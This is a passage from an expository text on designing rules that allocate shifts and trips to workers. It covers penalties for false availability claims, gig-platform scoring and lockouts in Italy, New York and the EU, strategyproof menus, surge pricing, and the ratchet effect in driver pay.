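Some of the rules above fail when workers claim time that they don't have. Under critical payments, for example, a worker can raise their pay by inventing a later free day. An allocator can remove that gain by checking declarations and penalising false ones. This doesn't require credits or a new pay scale, and it works even for a single shift. Most employers already have a basic check, because they can see who turns up.

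### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a shop worker falsely claims to be free on Tuesday evenings, and the claim brings extra hours on other days that are worth *g* to them. The manager finds out with probability *q*, usually by giving the worker a Tuesday shift that they then miss. The worker loses the extra hours and also suffers a penalty that costs them *L*. On average the lie is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*, so it doesn't pay if

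*L* > *g*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

If the extra hours are worth 15 and the manager catches one such lie in five, the penalty has to exceed 15 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 60. If the manager catches one in twenty, it has to exceed 285. Sometimes the worker keeps the gain even after the manager finds out. The lie is then worth *g* − *qL*, and the penalty has to exceed *g* / *q*, which is 75 or 300 in these two cases.

An allocator can therefore check rarely if it penalises heavily, but employers usually can't take much from a low-paid worker. Many countries limit deductions from wages, and the worst that most employers can do is stop offering work, which matters little to someone who can get work through other apps. If the worker can lose at most 30, the manager has to catch at least a third of the lies.

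The penalty must be larger if the manager sometimes penalises honest workers by mistake, perhaps because the clocking-in machine fails. If this happens with probability *e*, an honest worker loses *eL* on average, and the penalty has to exceed *g*(1 − *q*) / (*q* − *e*). With a 20% chance of catching a liar and a 10% chance of penalising an honest worker, the minimum penalty rises from 60 to 120. If honest workers are as likely as liars to be penalised, no penalty is large enough.

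All of this concerns over-declaring, because hidden free time rarely comes to light.

### A proof for machines

Zang and Andrade (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, people who rent out idle computers do best to declare their machines' full availability. In their scheme, each job goes to the cheapest machine that is free for long enough, and its owner receives the next-lowest price asked for a suitable machine, or the posted market price if that is lower.

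Giving each job to the machine with the shortest window that fits would save long windows for long jobs, but Zang and Andrade show that this rule can reward owners for understating their availability. In their example, one machine is free for two periods and costs its owner 3 per period to run, while another is free for four periods and costs 1. The market price is 5 per period, and a two-period job arrives. If both owners report honestly, the machine with the shorter window gets the job. If the other owner claims to have only two periods free, the machines tie, and that owner has a chance of earning (5 − 1) × 2 = 8.

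Under the cheapest-machine rule, the same owner gets the job without lying and earns (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. Declaring a shorter window can't move a machine up the queue, and it can disqualify the machine from longer jobs.

Zang and Andrade rule out over-declaring by assuming that the market always detects a machine that has taken a job too long for its true window, and that the penalty exceeds the largest payment any job could bring. This is the *g* / *q* condition with certain detection. Over-declaring then earns a machine nothing extra on jobs it could have done anyway, and makes it lose money on the others.

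The proof also assumes that owners are myopic, meaning that they want a job as soon as possible and ignore what might come later. It therefore doesn't cover the worker in the earlier example who hid being free on Monday to earn more on Tuesday.

For machines, it is reasonable to assume that false declarations are always detected. The market can pause a computing job, check the work and resume it on other hardware, and the owner can put down a deposit in advance. An employer can see that a courier is missing, but not whether the courier lied about being free or had an accident on the way to work. Zang and Andrade also assume that an idle machine has no other use, but people usually have other uses for their evenings.

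### Workers who aren't sure

Many workers don't know whether they will be free. Suppose one of them values a Saturday slot at 15 and faces a penalty of 60 for missing it. If their chance of missing it is *p*, declaring the slot is worth 15(1 − *p*) − 60*p* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 15 / 75, or 20%. So a worker who is 75% sure of being free does better not to declare the slot.

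The honest worker's calculation is the same as the liar's, except that the chance of missing the shift replaces the chance of detection. A penalty just large enough to deter liars therefore also stops honest workers from declaring if they are not certain enough of making the shift, and the less often the allocator catches liars, the more certain an honest worker has to be. The table assumes that the lie and the honest worker's slot are each worth 15.

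| Chance of catching a lie | Penalty needed to deter it | Honest workers stay silent if their chance of missing the slot is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 50% |
| 20% | 60 | 20% |
| 10% | 135 | 10% |
| 5% | 285 | 5% |

A penalty can also hurt the allocator. Suppose a filled Saturday shift is worth 40 to the store after wages, a no-show costs it 20, and the only candidate has a 40% chance of missing the shift. Without a penalty, the store can expect to gain 16 (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20) and the worker 9. With a no-show penalty of 60, the worker expects to lose 15, so they don't declare the slot and nobody works it.

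One remedy is to let workers cancel without penalty until the day before. Suppose a worker has a 30% chance of missing a shift and would know a day ahead in two thirds of those cases. Without free cancellation, they lose 7.5 on average by declaring the slot. With it, they face the penalty only 10% of the time and gain 4.5 on average. However, other workers can then claim every slot and drop the ones they don't want the day before.

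The store could instead excuse absences that have a good reason, though workers may then invent one.

### Scores that decide who works

Delivery apps mostly penalise workers by restricting their access to future work. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2025), the grocery apps Instacart and Shipt lower a worker's internal rating for cancelling trips or delivering late, and a low rating can mean fewer offers or removal from the app. Workers who rarely cancel and often accept offers get better access to work.

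An acceptance rate is a poor test of whether a worker is available. A courier who logs in and declines every order may have falsely claimed to be free, or may think the orders pay too little for the distance. A condition on acceptance rates penalises both kinds of courier.

In New York, couriers can avoid part of this problem by declaring limits in advance. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2026) tells them they can limit the distance of a delivery and the bridges or tunnels they use, and that apps can't offer them trips beyond those limits. It also says that penalising workers for exercising these rights is illegal. A courier who declines the same long trips one at a time may still see their acceptance rate fall, so they are better off stating the limit in advance, though these limits don't cover pay.

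Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their slots through a system that ranked them by reliability. The following week's calendar opened on Mondays at 11am to the riders with the best records, at 3pm to the next group and at 5pm to everyone else. A rider's record included the share of booked sessions they had attended or cancelled at least 24 hours ahead, and how often they had made themselves available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. The system therefore encouraged riders to book busy evenings but discouraged them from booking any they might miss. The penalty for a poor record was a later booking time, which hurt riders who needed the popular slots but hardly affected those who were happy with quiet ones.

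On 31 December 2020, in a case brought by three trade unions, the Tribunal of Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's score for riders was indirectly discriminatory. Riders who missed a session lost priority whether they had overslept, fallen ill, gone on strike or stayed at home with a sick child. The court held that this put people with protected reasons for absence, such as strikers, at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some injuries and for technical faults in the app, so it could evidently take account of reasons. The court awarded the unions €50,000 in damages. Under this ruling, an allocator that penalises absence has to take account of the reason for it.

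Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated similar scores at Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. Riders with high "excellence" scores chose their slots first, and riders could lose points by refusing orders or accepting them too slowly. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million after finding that the company hadn't properly explained the system to riders, made sure its results were accurate, or given riders a way to have a person review decisions.

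The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It found that Foodinho had passed riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders weren't working, and it banned the company from using facial recognition to check their identity. Closer monitoring makes false declarations easier to catch, but these decisions limit how closely an allocator can watch workers. The same limits would apply to heartbeat messages that included a worker's location.

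### Paid waiting and lockouts in New York

If waiting is unpaid, an app loses little when a courier logs in without meaning to work, so it has no strong reason to check. New York City changed this in December 2023, when it began enforcing minimum pay for app couriers. The rate, now $22.13 an hour, accounts for the time couriers spend logged in without a delivery.

Apps can calculate this pay in two ways. Suppose the rate is $20 an hour. One courier spends eight hours on deliveries and two waiting, and another spends four on deliveries and six waiting. Under the standard method, the app must pay the first at least $160 and the second at least $80 for their deliveries, and the two together at least $400 for all 20 hours. The rule doesn't set how the other $160 is divided. Under the alternative method, the app pays only for delivery time, but at a higher rate. Because the couriers spend 60%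 of their time on deliveries, the rate is $20 / 0.6 = $33.33 an hour, which also comes to $400. Apps can normally use the alternative method only if couriers spend at least 53% of their logged-in time on deliveries.

Neither method entitles an individual courier to pay just for being logged in, so a courier can't claim waiting pay while declining every order. The app bears the cost of idle couriers, so it has a reason to keep them out. The department reports that the restaurant delivery apps responded mainly by letting couriers choose scheduled shifts and limiting access at other times. The department's weekly averages come from the apps' own reports.

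| | July to September 2023 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers who made a delivery | 75,865 | 71,404 |
| Couriers who logged in but made none | 31,066 | 2,446 |
| Hours waiting | 1,050,727 | 260,349 |
| Hours on deliveries | 814,692 | 1,026,401 |
| App pay per hour, before tips | $5.05 | $21.04 |

In 2023, 29% of the couriers who logged in during a week made no deliveries. By 2025 the figure was 3%, so logging in had become a much better sign that someone would work. Not all of the earlier log-ins were false claims, since some couriers had probably seen no order worth taking and others were working for a rival app at the same time.

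The department concludes that couriers lost only unpaid time. Average weekly hours per courier were 17.4 in both periods, but that average leaves out anyone who couldn't log in at all. The Chamber of Progress argues in an industry-backed report that platforms were bound to limit log-ins and concentrate orders among a core group once they had to pay more for labour (described in Streetsblog NYC, 2026). Los Deliveristas Unidos, a couriers' group, regarded the lockouts as retaliation (Streetsblog NYC, 2024).

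Booked shifts also bring back the problem of uncertain availability, because a courier who is unexpectedly free on Thursday afternoon may not be able to log in. *Deactivations and app access issues for delivery workers* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) summarises a December 2024 city hearing at which an official described preferential scheduling and said that workers could be penalised for delays caused by traffic.

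Uber and Lyft drivers come under a different pay rule. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the minimum fare depends on the utilization rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with passengers. If drivers log two million hours and carry passengers for one million, the rate is 50%, and a trip that would otherwise pay $20 must pay $40. The commission wanted the companies to raise the rate by recruiting fewer drivers, but says they kept recruiting and locked out drivers who were already working.

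In this example, shutting out 250,000 idle hours would raise the rate to 57%. If the commission then used that figure to set pay, drivers would earn only $35 for the same trip. The drivers were honestly trying to declare themselves free, while the companies distorted the record of who was available.

Commissioner David Do told a hearing in 2025 that this was the main purpose of the 2024 lockouts, according to citymeetings.nyc (2025). The companies said the pay rule forced them to limit access. Bloomberg's investigation drew on more than 5,300 screenshots and about 120 interviews with drivers. The investigation found lockouts in nearly every hour of the day, even when demand was high, according to aritang's summary in *Once upon a time…*.

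The commission adopted new rules in June 2025. It calculated the new time-based rate, 53.3%, from the twelve months before the lockouts. amNewYork reported that companies must now give 72 hours' notice before restricting access and must let drivers stay logged in for up to 16 hours once a shift begins, with limited exceptions. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* instead describes 16 hours as the longest lockout the rules allow.

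Delivery apps can still remove couriers with little explanation. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that the delivery company Relay closed a courier's account after he messaged to say he had been in an accident. From January 2027, a city law will require delivery apps to give notice and a reason before permanently removing a courier, and to provide an appeal, though temporary lockouts are exempt. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing to stop the law (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Uber and Lyft also sued over a similar law for drivers, saying it would make them keep dangerous ones. A federal court blocked that law, and *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* (Law360) reports that unions have asked an appeals court to revive it.

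### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through apps and websites, which about 43 million people in the EU use to find work. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

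Under the Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. This goes further than New York's law for couriers, which covers only permanent removal. It is less clear whether moving a rider from the 11am booking group to the 5pm one would count as restricting their account. Platforms also must not collect personal data while someone is neither offering nor doing platform work, which rules out some ways of checking whether a worker who claimed to be busy was free.

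These rights should mean that fewer honest workers are penalised, because a rider who was in hospital can explain this to someone who can correct the score. The score can also only influence what workers declare if they know what lowers it. But a platform that explains its checks also shows workers which false claims it is unlikely to catch.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. About half of the other 24 states were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that four states had met the deadline and that unions feared others would use the change to weaken existing protections.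 The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists with the other three.

In the remaining states, workers generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, so a rider with a low score has to rely on older law, as the unions did in Bologna. The Directive also doesn't cover a supermarket that ranks its own staff by reliability, although general data protection and discrimination laws still apply.

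## Letting workers choose instead of asking them

An employer that can't cheaply check declarations, or can't lawfully penalise false ones, could stop asking for them and instead post its shifts or trips with the pay for each, letting workers take the ones they want. A worker who takes a Tuesday shift must work it or miss it, so claiming spare time now has a consequence. These choices also don't go out of date, as the freelancers' claims of 30 spare hours a week did. Many workers also like choosing. In a survey conducted for Uber and cited by Gurvich and colleagues, 85% of drivers gave more flexibility in their schedule as a reason for driving.

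### Every strategyproof rule is a menu

Theory also supports letting workers choose instead of asking for their availability, because any strategyproof rule already works like a menu. If the other workers' reports are held fixed, the menu contains every result that one worker could get by sending different reports. An entry might be a shift with its pay, or a number of hours. The worker can't change the menu, because it already covers everything they could report.

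A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each worker their favourite outcome from a menu that doesn't depend on their own report. With the other workers' reports held fixed, the menu is the set of outcomes a worker could get by changing their own report. If the rule is strategyproof, an honest report must give the worker their favourite outcome on this menu, or they would gain by sending a different report. Conversely, if a rule sets each worker's menu using only the other workers' reports, and gives the worker the outcome their own report ranks highest, a false report can't get them anything they like better. Economists call this the taxation principle, because a government similarly publishes a tax schedule and lets people choose how much to earn.

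Several rules described earlier are menus in this sense. When three workers with costs of 10, 12 and 20 compete for one job in a Vickrey auction, the cheapest worker's menu is "the job for 12, or nothing". Under the uniform rule, the worker who wanted 12 hours could have any number from 5 to 12.5. The rule that filled the Friday shift first also produces a menu. If the others are honest, a worker can have either a one-third chance each of Friday, Saturday and nothing, or a one-half chance each of Saturday and nothing. The rule isn't strategyproof because it gives honest workers the first lottery when they would prefer the second.

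The argument assumes that any worker can send any report. Some rules are strategyproof only because workers cannot tell certain lies, and the menus for those rules need conditions. Under critical payments, for example, Monday's job pays 20 only to a worker who is also free on Tuesday, so the menu would have to include "Monday's job for 20, if you clock in on Tuesday too".

A worker choosing from a menu doesn't have to trust a calculation they can't see. They also reveal less, because accepting a job for 12 shows that 12 is enough but not whether they would have accepted 10.

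The allocator, however, has to write the menu before it knows what the others would have reported. In the example, a posted price of 9 attracts nobody, and a price of 11 attracts only the cheapest worker. At 15 two workers want the job, and if the allocator draws lots, the one with a cost of 12 may get it. Workers still do best to accept any price above their cost, whatever the others do, but the auction would have given the job to the right worker at the right price. Workers can instead choose in turn, each from what the earlier ones left. This needs no prices, but the last worker gets the worst menu.

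### Logging on at will

Ride-hailing companies and work-from-home call centres let workers decide hour by hour whether to work, and control staffing mainly through pay. Gurvich and colleagues model workers who log on only if the pay exceeds their private threshold. They compare a company that relies on these workers with one that can order in as many people as it likes at the same pay.

Suppose a served customer brings in *p* and each worker serves one customer an hour. A firm that gives orders should hire until the chance of having too few workers is *η* / *p*, where *η* is the hourly pay. If workers choose for themselves, that chance rises to

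(*η* + *F*(*η*) / *f*(*η*)) / *p*,

where *F*(*η*) is the share of workers whose threshold is below *η*, and *f* is the density of the thresholds. The extra term appears because the firm has to raise pay to attract one more worker, and the rise also goes to everyone who would have come for less.

For example, a firm earns 40 per customer and has a pool of 200 workers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 40. Demand is equally likely to be any number up to 100 in a quiet hour, and any number up to 300 in a busy hour.

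| | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that maximises the firm's profit | 10 | 15 |
| Workers who log on | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of having too few | 50% | 75% |
| Workers the firm would order in at the same pay | 75 | 188 |
| Chance of having too few if it could | 25% | 37.5% |

To get a 51st worker in the quiet hour, the firm must pay everyone 10.20, which adds 20.20 to the wage bill, about twice what the extra worker receives. So the firm stops at 50. In the busy hour it pays more but is short of workers more often, and Gurvich and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They find the same pattern for evenly spread demand when the firm can also raise its prices to customers.

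The firm can reduce the problem by recruiting more people. With a pool of 600, it would pay 10 / 2 = 5 in the quiet hour and 75 people would log on. A larger pool therefore helps customers and the firm but lowers hourly pay.

A minimum wage removes this saving. If the firm has to pay at least 20 an hour, it wants 150 workers in the busy hour. Half the pool will work for 20, so it recruits 300 people. In the quiet hour 150 of them still want to work, but the firm needs only 50 and shuts out the other 100. Gurvich and colleagues show that such a firm always limits access when demand is low. In their model the firm accepts the minimum to keep its workers, but New York's legal minimums for couriers and drivers had a similar effect. A firm that pays per trip still needs a limit, because otherwise too many workers would share too few trips.

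Some busy hours are also less popular than others. If only a quarter of the pool would work on Saturday night for 20, the firm needs a pool of 600 to fill its 150 places. On a weekday evening when half the pool is willing, 300 people would then compete for 150 places.

Apps that limit how many people can work at once have to decide who gets the places. *Workforce Scheduling with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Besbes, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that allocates time slots to workers who differ in when they like to work. It compares allocation policies by how many workers they supply through the day and by the workers' effective wages. Several types of policy now in use do badly because they don't let workers fully express their preferences or can't account for differences between workers.

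Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that lets workers state which times they prefer and favours full-time workers over part-time ones. They prove guarantees for both measures and run ride-hailing simulations calibrated on New York City data. They conclude that the policy can raise effective wages without reducing the supply of workers.

This brings back a form of declaration, which is justified because a driver who picks slots one at a time might end up with two hours in the morning and two in the evening when they wanted four hours together or none. Priority for full-time workers may also give part-timers a reason to ask for more hours than they want, unless that priority depends on the hours they actually work.

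### Shift offers that senior staff can take back

Other employers use choice to fill shifts at short notice. Merinio, a Canadian scheduling company, runs a system that covers about 15,000 employees and 1.4 million shifts a year (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, *Notification Timing for On-Demand Personnel Scheduling*, 2023). When a client such as an amusement park needs extra staff, the system sends phone notifications to eligible employees in order of seniority. They can accept a shift, decline it or ignore the message, and the system treats anyone who doesn't reply as unavailable that day. It still uses availability data to decide who is eligible, but workers don't have to commit to shifts in advance.

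Senior employees often reply slowly, and juniors may meanwhile claim shifts the seniors want. The system therefore lets a senior employee who replies within a set time, three hours in practice, take a shift from a junior. The displaced junior can then take a shift from someone more junior still, so one reply can displace several people in turn. If everyone replies in time and takes the best shift open to them, the result is the same as if they had chosen one after another in order of seniority. Nobody gains by claiming a shift other than their favourite. But a junior who accepts a shift has to keep the time free even though they may lose the shift.

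The employer can reduce displacements by waiting for senior staff to reply before notifying juniors, but if it waits too long, some shifts stay empty. Gawas and colleagues studied this trade-off using 23,204 response times from 2018 to 2020. Only about half of the employees responded, many of them within a minute. The researchers then simulated a six-hour window in which 150 employees could fill 50 shifts, assuming that everyone wanted the same shifts, which produces the most displacements.

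| When the system sends notifications | Average displacements | Average unfilled shifts |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 671 | 0 |
| To three people every seven minutes | 116 | 0.03 |
| On a varying timetable learned from simulated days | 83 | 0.10 |
| With perfect knowledge of response times | 2 | 0 |

The company had been notifying five people a minute, which the researchers found caused more displacements than notifying three every seven minutes. The last row shows that nearly all of the disruption comes from not knowing when people will reply. A few slow responders cause most of it, since the others either answer quickly or never do.

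An employer could avoid displacements by making every acceptance final. Shifts would then go to whoever checked their phone first, and seniority would count for less.

### Refusing a trip

Ride-hailing drivers choose whether to log on and whether to accept each trip, and both choices give information about the pay they will work for. A driver who stays offline at 20 an hour but logs on at 25 has a reservation wage somewhere between the two. In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues used a large field experiment at Uber and detailed data on pay and working times to estimate drivers' reservation wages without asking for them. If a company uses such estimates to set a driver's next offer, that offer depends on the driver's own past behaviour, and drivers who see only their own offers will find this hard to detect.

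Even with the same prices for everyone, drivers may gain by refusing trips. If demand never changed, a company could prevent this by paying a constant rate per minute. Refusing short trips to wait for long ones would then gain nothing, because the driver would lose as much time waiting as they saved. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) prove this in *Driver Surge Pricing*, then show that it fails when there are surges, which are short periods of high demand and higher pay.

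Ride-hailing companies traditionally multiplied the whole fare by a surge factor, so a driver who started a long trip during a surge kept earning the higher rate even if the surge ended before the trip did. A driver who took a short trip might find that the surge had ended by the time they were free.

Suppose the ordinary fare is 50 cents a minute, so a 10-minute trip pays $5 and a 40-minute trip pays $20. During a surge, the company either multiplies fares by 1.6 or adds $7.50 to each. If the two lengths are equally common, both methods cost the company the same. A driver receives a request for a 10-minute trip and expects a 40-minute one two minutes later. The surge will end in less than 10 minutes, and after that the driver can earn the ordinary rate without waiting.

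| Driver's choice | Fare × 1.6 | Fare + $7.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10-minute trip, then do 32 minutes of ordinary work | $24.00 | $28.50 |
| Refuse it, wait two minutes and take the 40-minute trip | $32.00 | $27.50 |

The driver gains $8 by refusing under the multiplier, but under the additive surge they get the same $7.50 either way, and refusing only costs them two minutes of pay.

Additive surge creates the opposite problem when a surge lasts long. If this one lasted 40 minutes, a driver could refuse the 40-minute trip, which pays $27.50, and take four 10-minute trips for $50 instead. The multiplier would pay $32 either way. This agrees with Garg and Nazerzadeh's calculations, in which additive surge works better when surges are short and rare, and multiplicative surge works better when they last.

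They also derive a formula that makes accepting every surge trip the best choice. It pays

*w*(*τ*) = *mτ* + *z* × *q*(*τ*)

for a trip of length *τ*, where *m* and *z* are constants and *q*(*τ*) is the probability that the surge is off when the trip ends. If surges end at rate *λ* and begin at rate *μ*, then

*q*(*τ*) = *λ* / (*λ* + *μ*) × (1 − e^(−(*λ* + *μ*)*τ*)).

For example, if surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them last an hour, *q* is 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute one. The second part of the pay is therefore 1.7 times as large for the longer trip. A multiplier would make the bonus four times as large, and an additive bonus would be the same for both trips. Since *q* levels off as trips get longer, an additive bonus is a good approximation except for very short trips.

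Pay is harder to set for ordinary periods, because a driver on a long trip may miss the next surge. The formula for those periods can compensate by paying more per minute for longer trips. But if surges pay far more than ordinary work, drivers will turn down some ordinary trips under any formula, because they would rather wait for a surge.

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the two simpler methods on 503,383 trips from early 2017 by drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit company in Texas that used a multiplier. For each trip, they compared what the driver earned over the next 90 minutes with what a nearby free driver earned. As the surge factor rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers. Short trips didn't, and drivers would often have earned more by refusing them. When the researchers recalculated the fares with an additive surge that cost the same, trips of all lengths became more valuable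 as the surge rose. In high surges, short trips gained about $15 an hour.

These earnings are simulated and assume that drivers wouldn't change their behaviour. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, which was already switching to additive surge, partly because of this research. Still, the calculation uses real trips and shows the problem the theory predicts.

Companies can also discourage refusals by hiding a trip's length until the driver reaches the passenger. Drivers get around this by phoning passengers to ask where they are going and cancelling the trips they don't want. Under Garg and Nazerzadeh's formula, drivers would accept every surge trip even if they knew its length.

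### Prices for each time and place

A trip's value to a driver also depends on where it ends. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) gives the example of a driver at a stadium ten minutes before the Super Bowl ends. If the company prices trips using only current demand, a driver who accepts a trip now makes at most 5 after costs over the next half-hour, while one who refuses and waits for the crowd makes 25.

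Their solution is to set the price of a trip from place *a* at time *t* to place *b* as

price = Φ(*a*, *t*) − Φ(*b*, arrival time) + trip cost,

where Φ is the amount that one more driver at that place and time would add to the total value of all trips, after costs. A driver who leaves a valuable place gets compensation for leaving it, and a trip to a quiet suburb pays more than an equally long trip to a busy area.

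In the example, one more driver at the stadium when the game ends would add 60 to the total gain. One more driver where a 10-minute trip from the stadium ends would reduce it by 5, because there is no work left there and finishing early costs 5. The trip costs 10 to drive, so its price is 60 + 5 + 10 = 75. A driver who waits ten minutes for that trip keeps 50 after costs of 10 for waiting, 10 for the trip and 5 for finishing early. Under these prices, every route open to any of the three drivers leaves 50, so nobody gains by refusing. The three drivers and their passengers gain 205 in total, compared with at most 25 under the simpler pricing.

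If the company publishes these prices once and never changes them, following the plan is each driver's best choice whatever the others do. But then the company can't react when a driver gets stuck or goes the wrong way. If it recalculates the prices, one driver's choices affect what the others can earn. Ma and colleagues' full method recalculates, so accepting every trip is best for a driver only as long as the others accept theirs. They prove that no method can make accepting best whatever the others do while also getting the most value from the trips, balancing its budget and treating drivers and passengers in the same position equally.

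The method also assumes that the company knows all demand and all drivers' positions for the next half-hour or so, and that drivers don't mind where they finish. If they do mind, suitable prices may not exist. The company could ask drivers where and when they will start. Ma and colleagues show that a driver gains nothing by giving a false answer and sticking to it, but may gain by naming one place and starting somewhere else, so the company would still need to check the answers.

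### Hours that nobody chooses

A menu can't guarantee cover for unpopular hours. Suppose the firm with 200 workers also wants cover on Christmas night, when their thresholds are spread between 30 and 70. To get 50 of them, it would have to pay 40 an hour. That is all the firm earns from a customer, so it would accept far fewer workers or close. A hospital ward has to stay open, and if its pay is fixed, it can't make the night shift more attractive. It has to order someone in or make each nurse take a share of nights, as physics collaborations do with shifts. Without either, shifts can go uncovered, as they did at the hospital where nurses filled the schedule together.

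Choices also come later than declarations. A manager who asks in March about availability in August can hire for the gaps, but one who posts the August shifts in July learns of the gaps only when nobody takes the shifts. Even then, an untaken shift doesn't show whether people were busy, thought the pay too low, or were holding out for more. On platforms where prices rise when drivers are scarce, drivers can log off together to cause a shortage.

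## Whether the allocator will use a declaration against the worker

The proofs that honest reporting is a worker's best choice all assume commitment, meaning that the allocator can bind itself to follow its announced rule and to use workers' reports only as stated. Without commitment, the allocator may use what a worker honestly reports today to offer worse terms next week, so honesty may not be the best choice even under a strategyproof rule.

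The problem can arise without software or variable pay. A shop worker who covers one Sunday as a favour may become the person the manager calls every Sunday. But the problem is easiest to see when pay varies.

### Twelve today, twelve tomorrow

Suppose a company earns 20 from a trip and offers a driver 12 to do it. It will have an identical trip tomorrow. Half of its drivers have a reservation wage of 10 and the other half 16, and it can't tell which are which. If the driver accepts 12, the company offers 12 again tomorrow. If the driver refuses, the company concludes that their reservation wage is 16 and offers 16 tomorrow.

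For a driver with a reservation wage of 10, accepting is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and refusing is worth 0 + 6 = 6. The driver therefore refuses a trip worth taking, and today's passenger goes without a car. The cause is the ratchet effect, the loss a worker suffers when an allocator uses information the worker reveals today to set worse terms tomorrow. The loss could be even larger here. Only drivers with low reservation wages would accept 12, so the company could cut tomorrow's offer to 10 after an acceptance.

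The company can avoid this problem by paying for the information. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the driver will work tomorrow. Refusing today is then worth 3 on average to a cheap driver, who will therefore accept 13 today even though tomorrow's offer will be 10. An expensive driver refuses 13 and is offered 16 tomorrow. The table compares this with two promises the company could make instead.

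| What the company does | Cheap driver's gain | Expensive driver's gain | Company's average profit per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 13 today and uses the answer to set tomorrow's offer | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Promises everyone 10 on both days | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Promises everyone 16 on both days | 9 | 0 | 6 |

Under either promise, refusing today can't change tomorrow's offer, so drivers have no reason to hide what they would accept. But a promise doesn't necessarily leave drivers better off. The company would rather promise 10 than 16, and a driver willing to work for little would do better if the company used drivers' answers to set later offers than if it promised 10.

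The company also earns less by using the answers than by promising 10, because drivers expect this and demand more pay in return. If drivers thought only about today's pay, the company could offer 10 today, learn each driver's type without paying extra, and earn 8.5. So an allocator gains most from reusing answers when workers don't know that it does.

### When workers can trust an auctioneer

An allocator can also break its word within a single round. In the Vickrey auction between workers who asked for 10, 12 and 20, the winner should receive 12. But only the allocator sees all the asks, so it can tell the winner that the next-lowest ask was 10.50, and no worker can prove otherwise. Workers who suspect this will start to pad their asks.

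Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder would notice. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules anyway. They consider the most profitable auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution. Among these, the only credible sealed-bid auction is the first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, and it isn't strategyproof. The only auction in this group that is both credible and strategyproof is the ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left.

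In hiring, the equivalent of an ascending auction is a wage that falls until one worker is left. Suppose workers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 30, and the job is worth 30 to a store. The store's best starting wage is then 15. The worker with a cost of 20 doesn't take part, and the one with a cost of 12 drops out at 12. The store should now hire the last worker at 12, for a gain of 18. It could pretend someone else is still bidding and lower the wage to 11. But it knows only that the last worker's cost is below 12, so there is a one-in-twelve chance that they will leave. The store's expected gain would fall to 19 × 11/12, or about 17.4.

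With sealed asks, the store would know that the worker's cost was 10 and could safely pay just above that. The falling wage, like a menu, gives the store less information to reuse next week.

### Pay that differs from driver to driver

Most of the evidence on whether companies use workers' answers in this way comes from ride-hailing. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) argues that companies use data on location, behaviour, demand and supply to pay people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, and that some may pay as little as they calculate a worker will accept. Dubal spent several years among on-demand drivers who were organising in California, and many of those who depended most on the work compared their pay to gambling. Such research can show how drivers experience their pay, but not how Uber calculates an offer. Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination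 is also much broader than the ratchet effect, because it includes pay that varies with demand.

Uber denies setting pay this way. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*, the company said in January 2023 that Dubal's central premise was wrong, and that it didn't consider drivers' acceptance rates, total earnings or trip history when calculating fares. Dubal says there is no way to judge the accuracy of an earlier denial. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch said there was no evidence that Uber did this, but that its secrecy made the question impossible to check.

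In February 2024, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company wanted to target trips using drivers' preferences or behavioural patterns, "offering the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver". Uber told Computer Weekly that he was talking about preferences, and that it was still "categorically false" to say the company used personal data to set fares.

Dubal's account and Uber's could both be true, because Dubal's definition covers decisions about who gets which work as well as pay, whereas Uber's denial concerns how it calculates fares. Suppose a company prices a trip at 12 for everyone but offers it first to drivers who have accepted 12 before. The fare doesn't depend on the driver, but drivers who accept low fares will be offered more of them.

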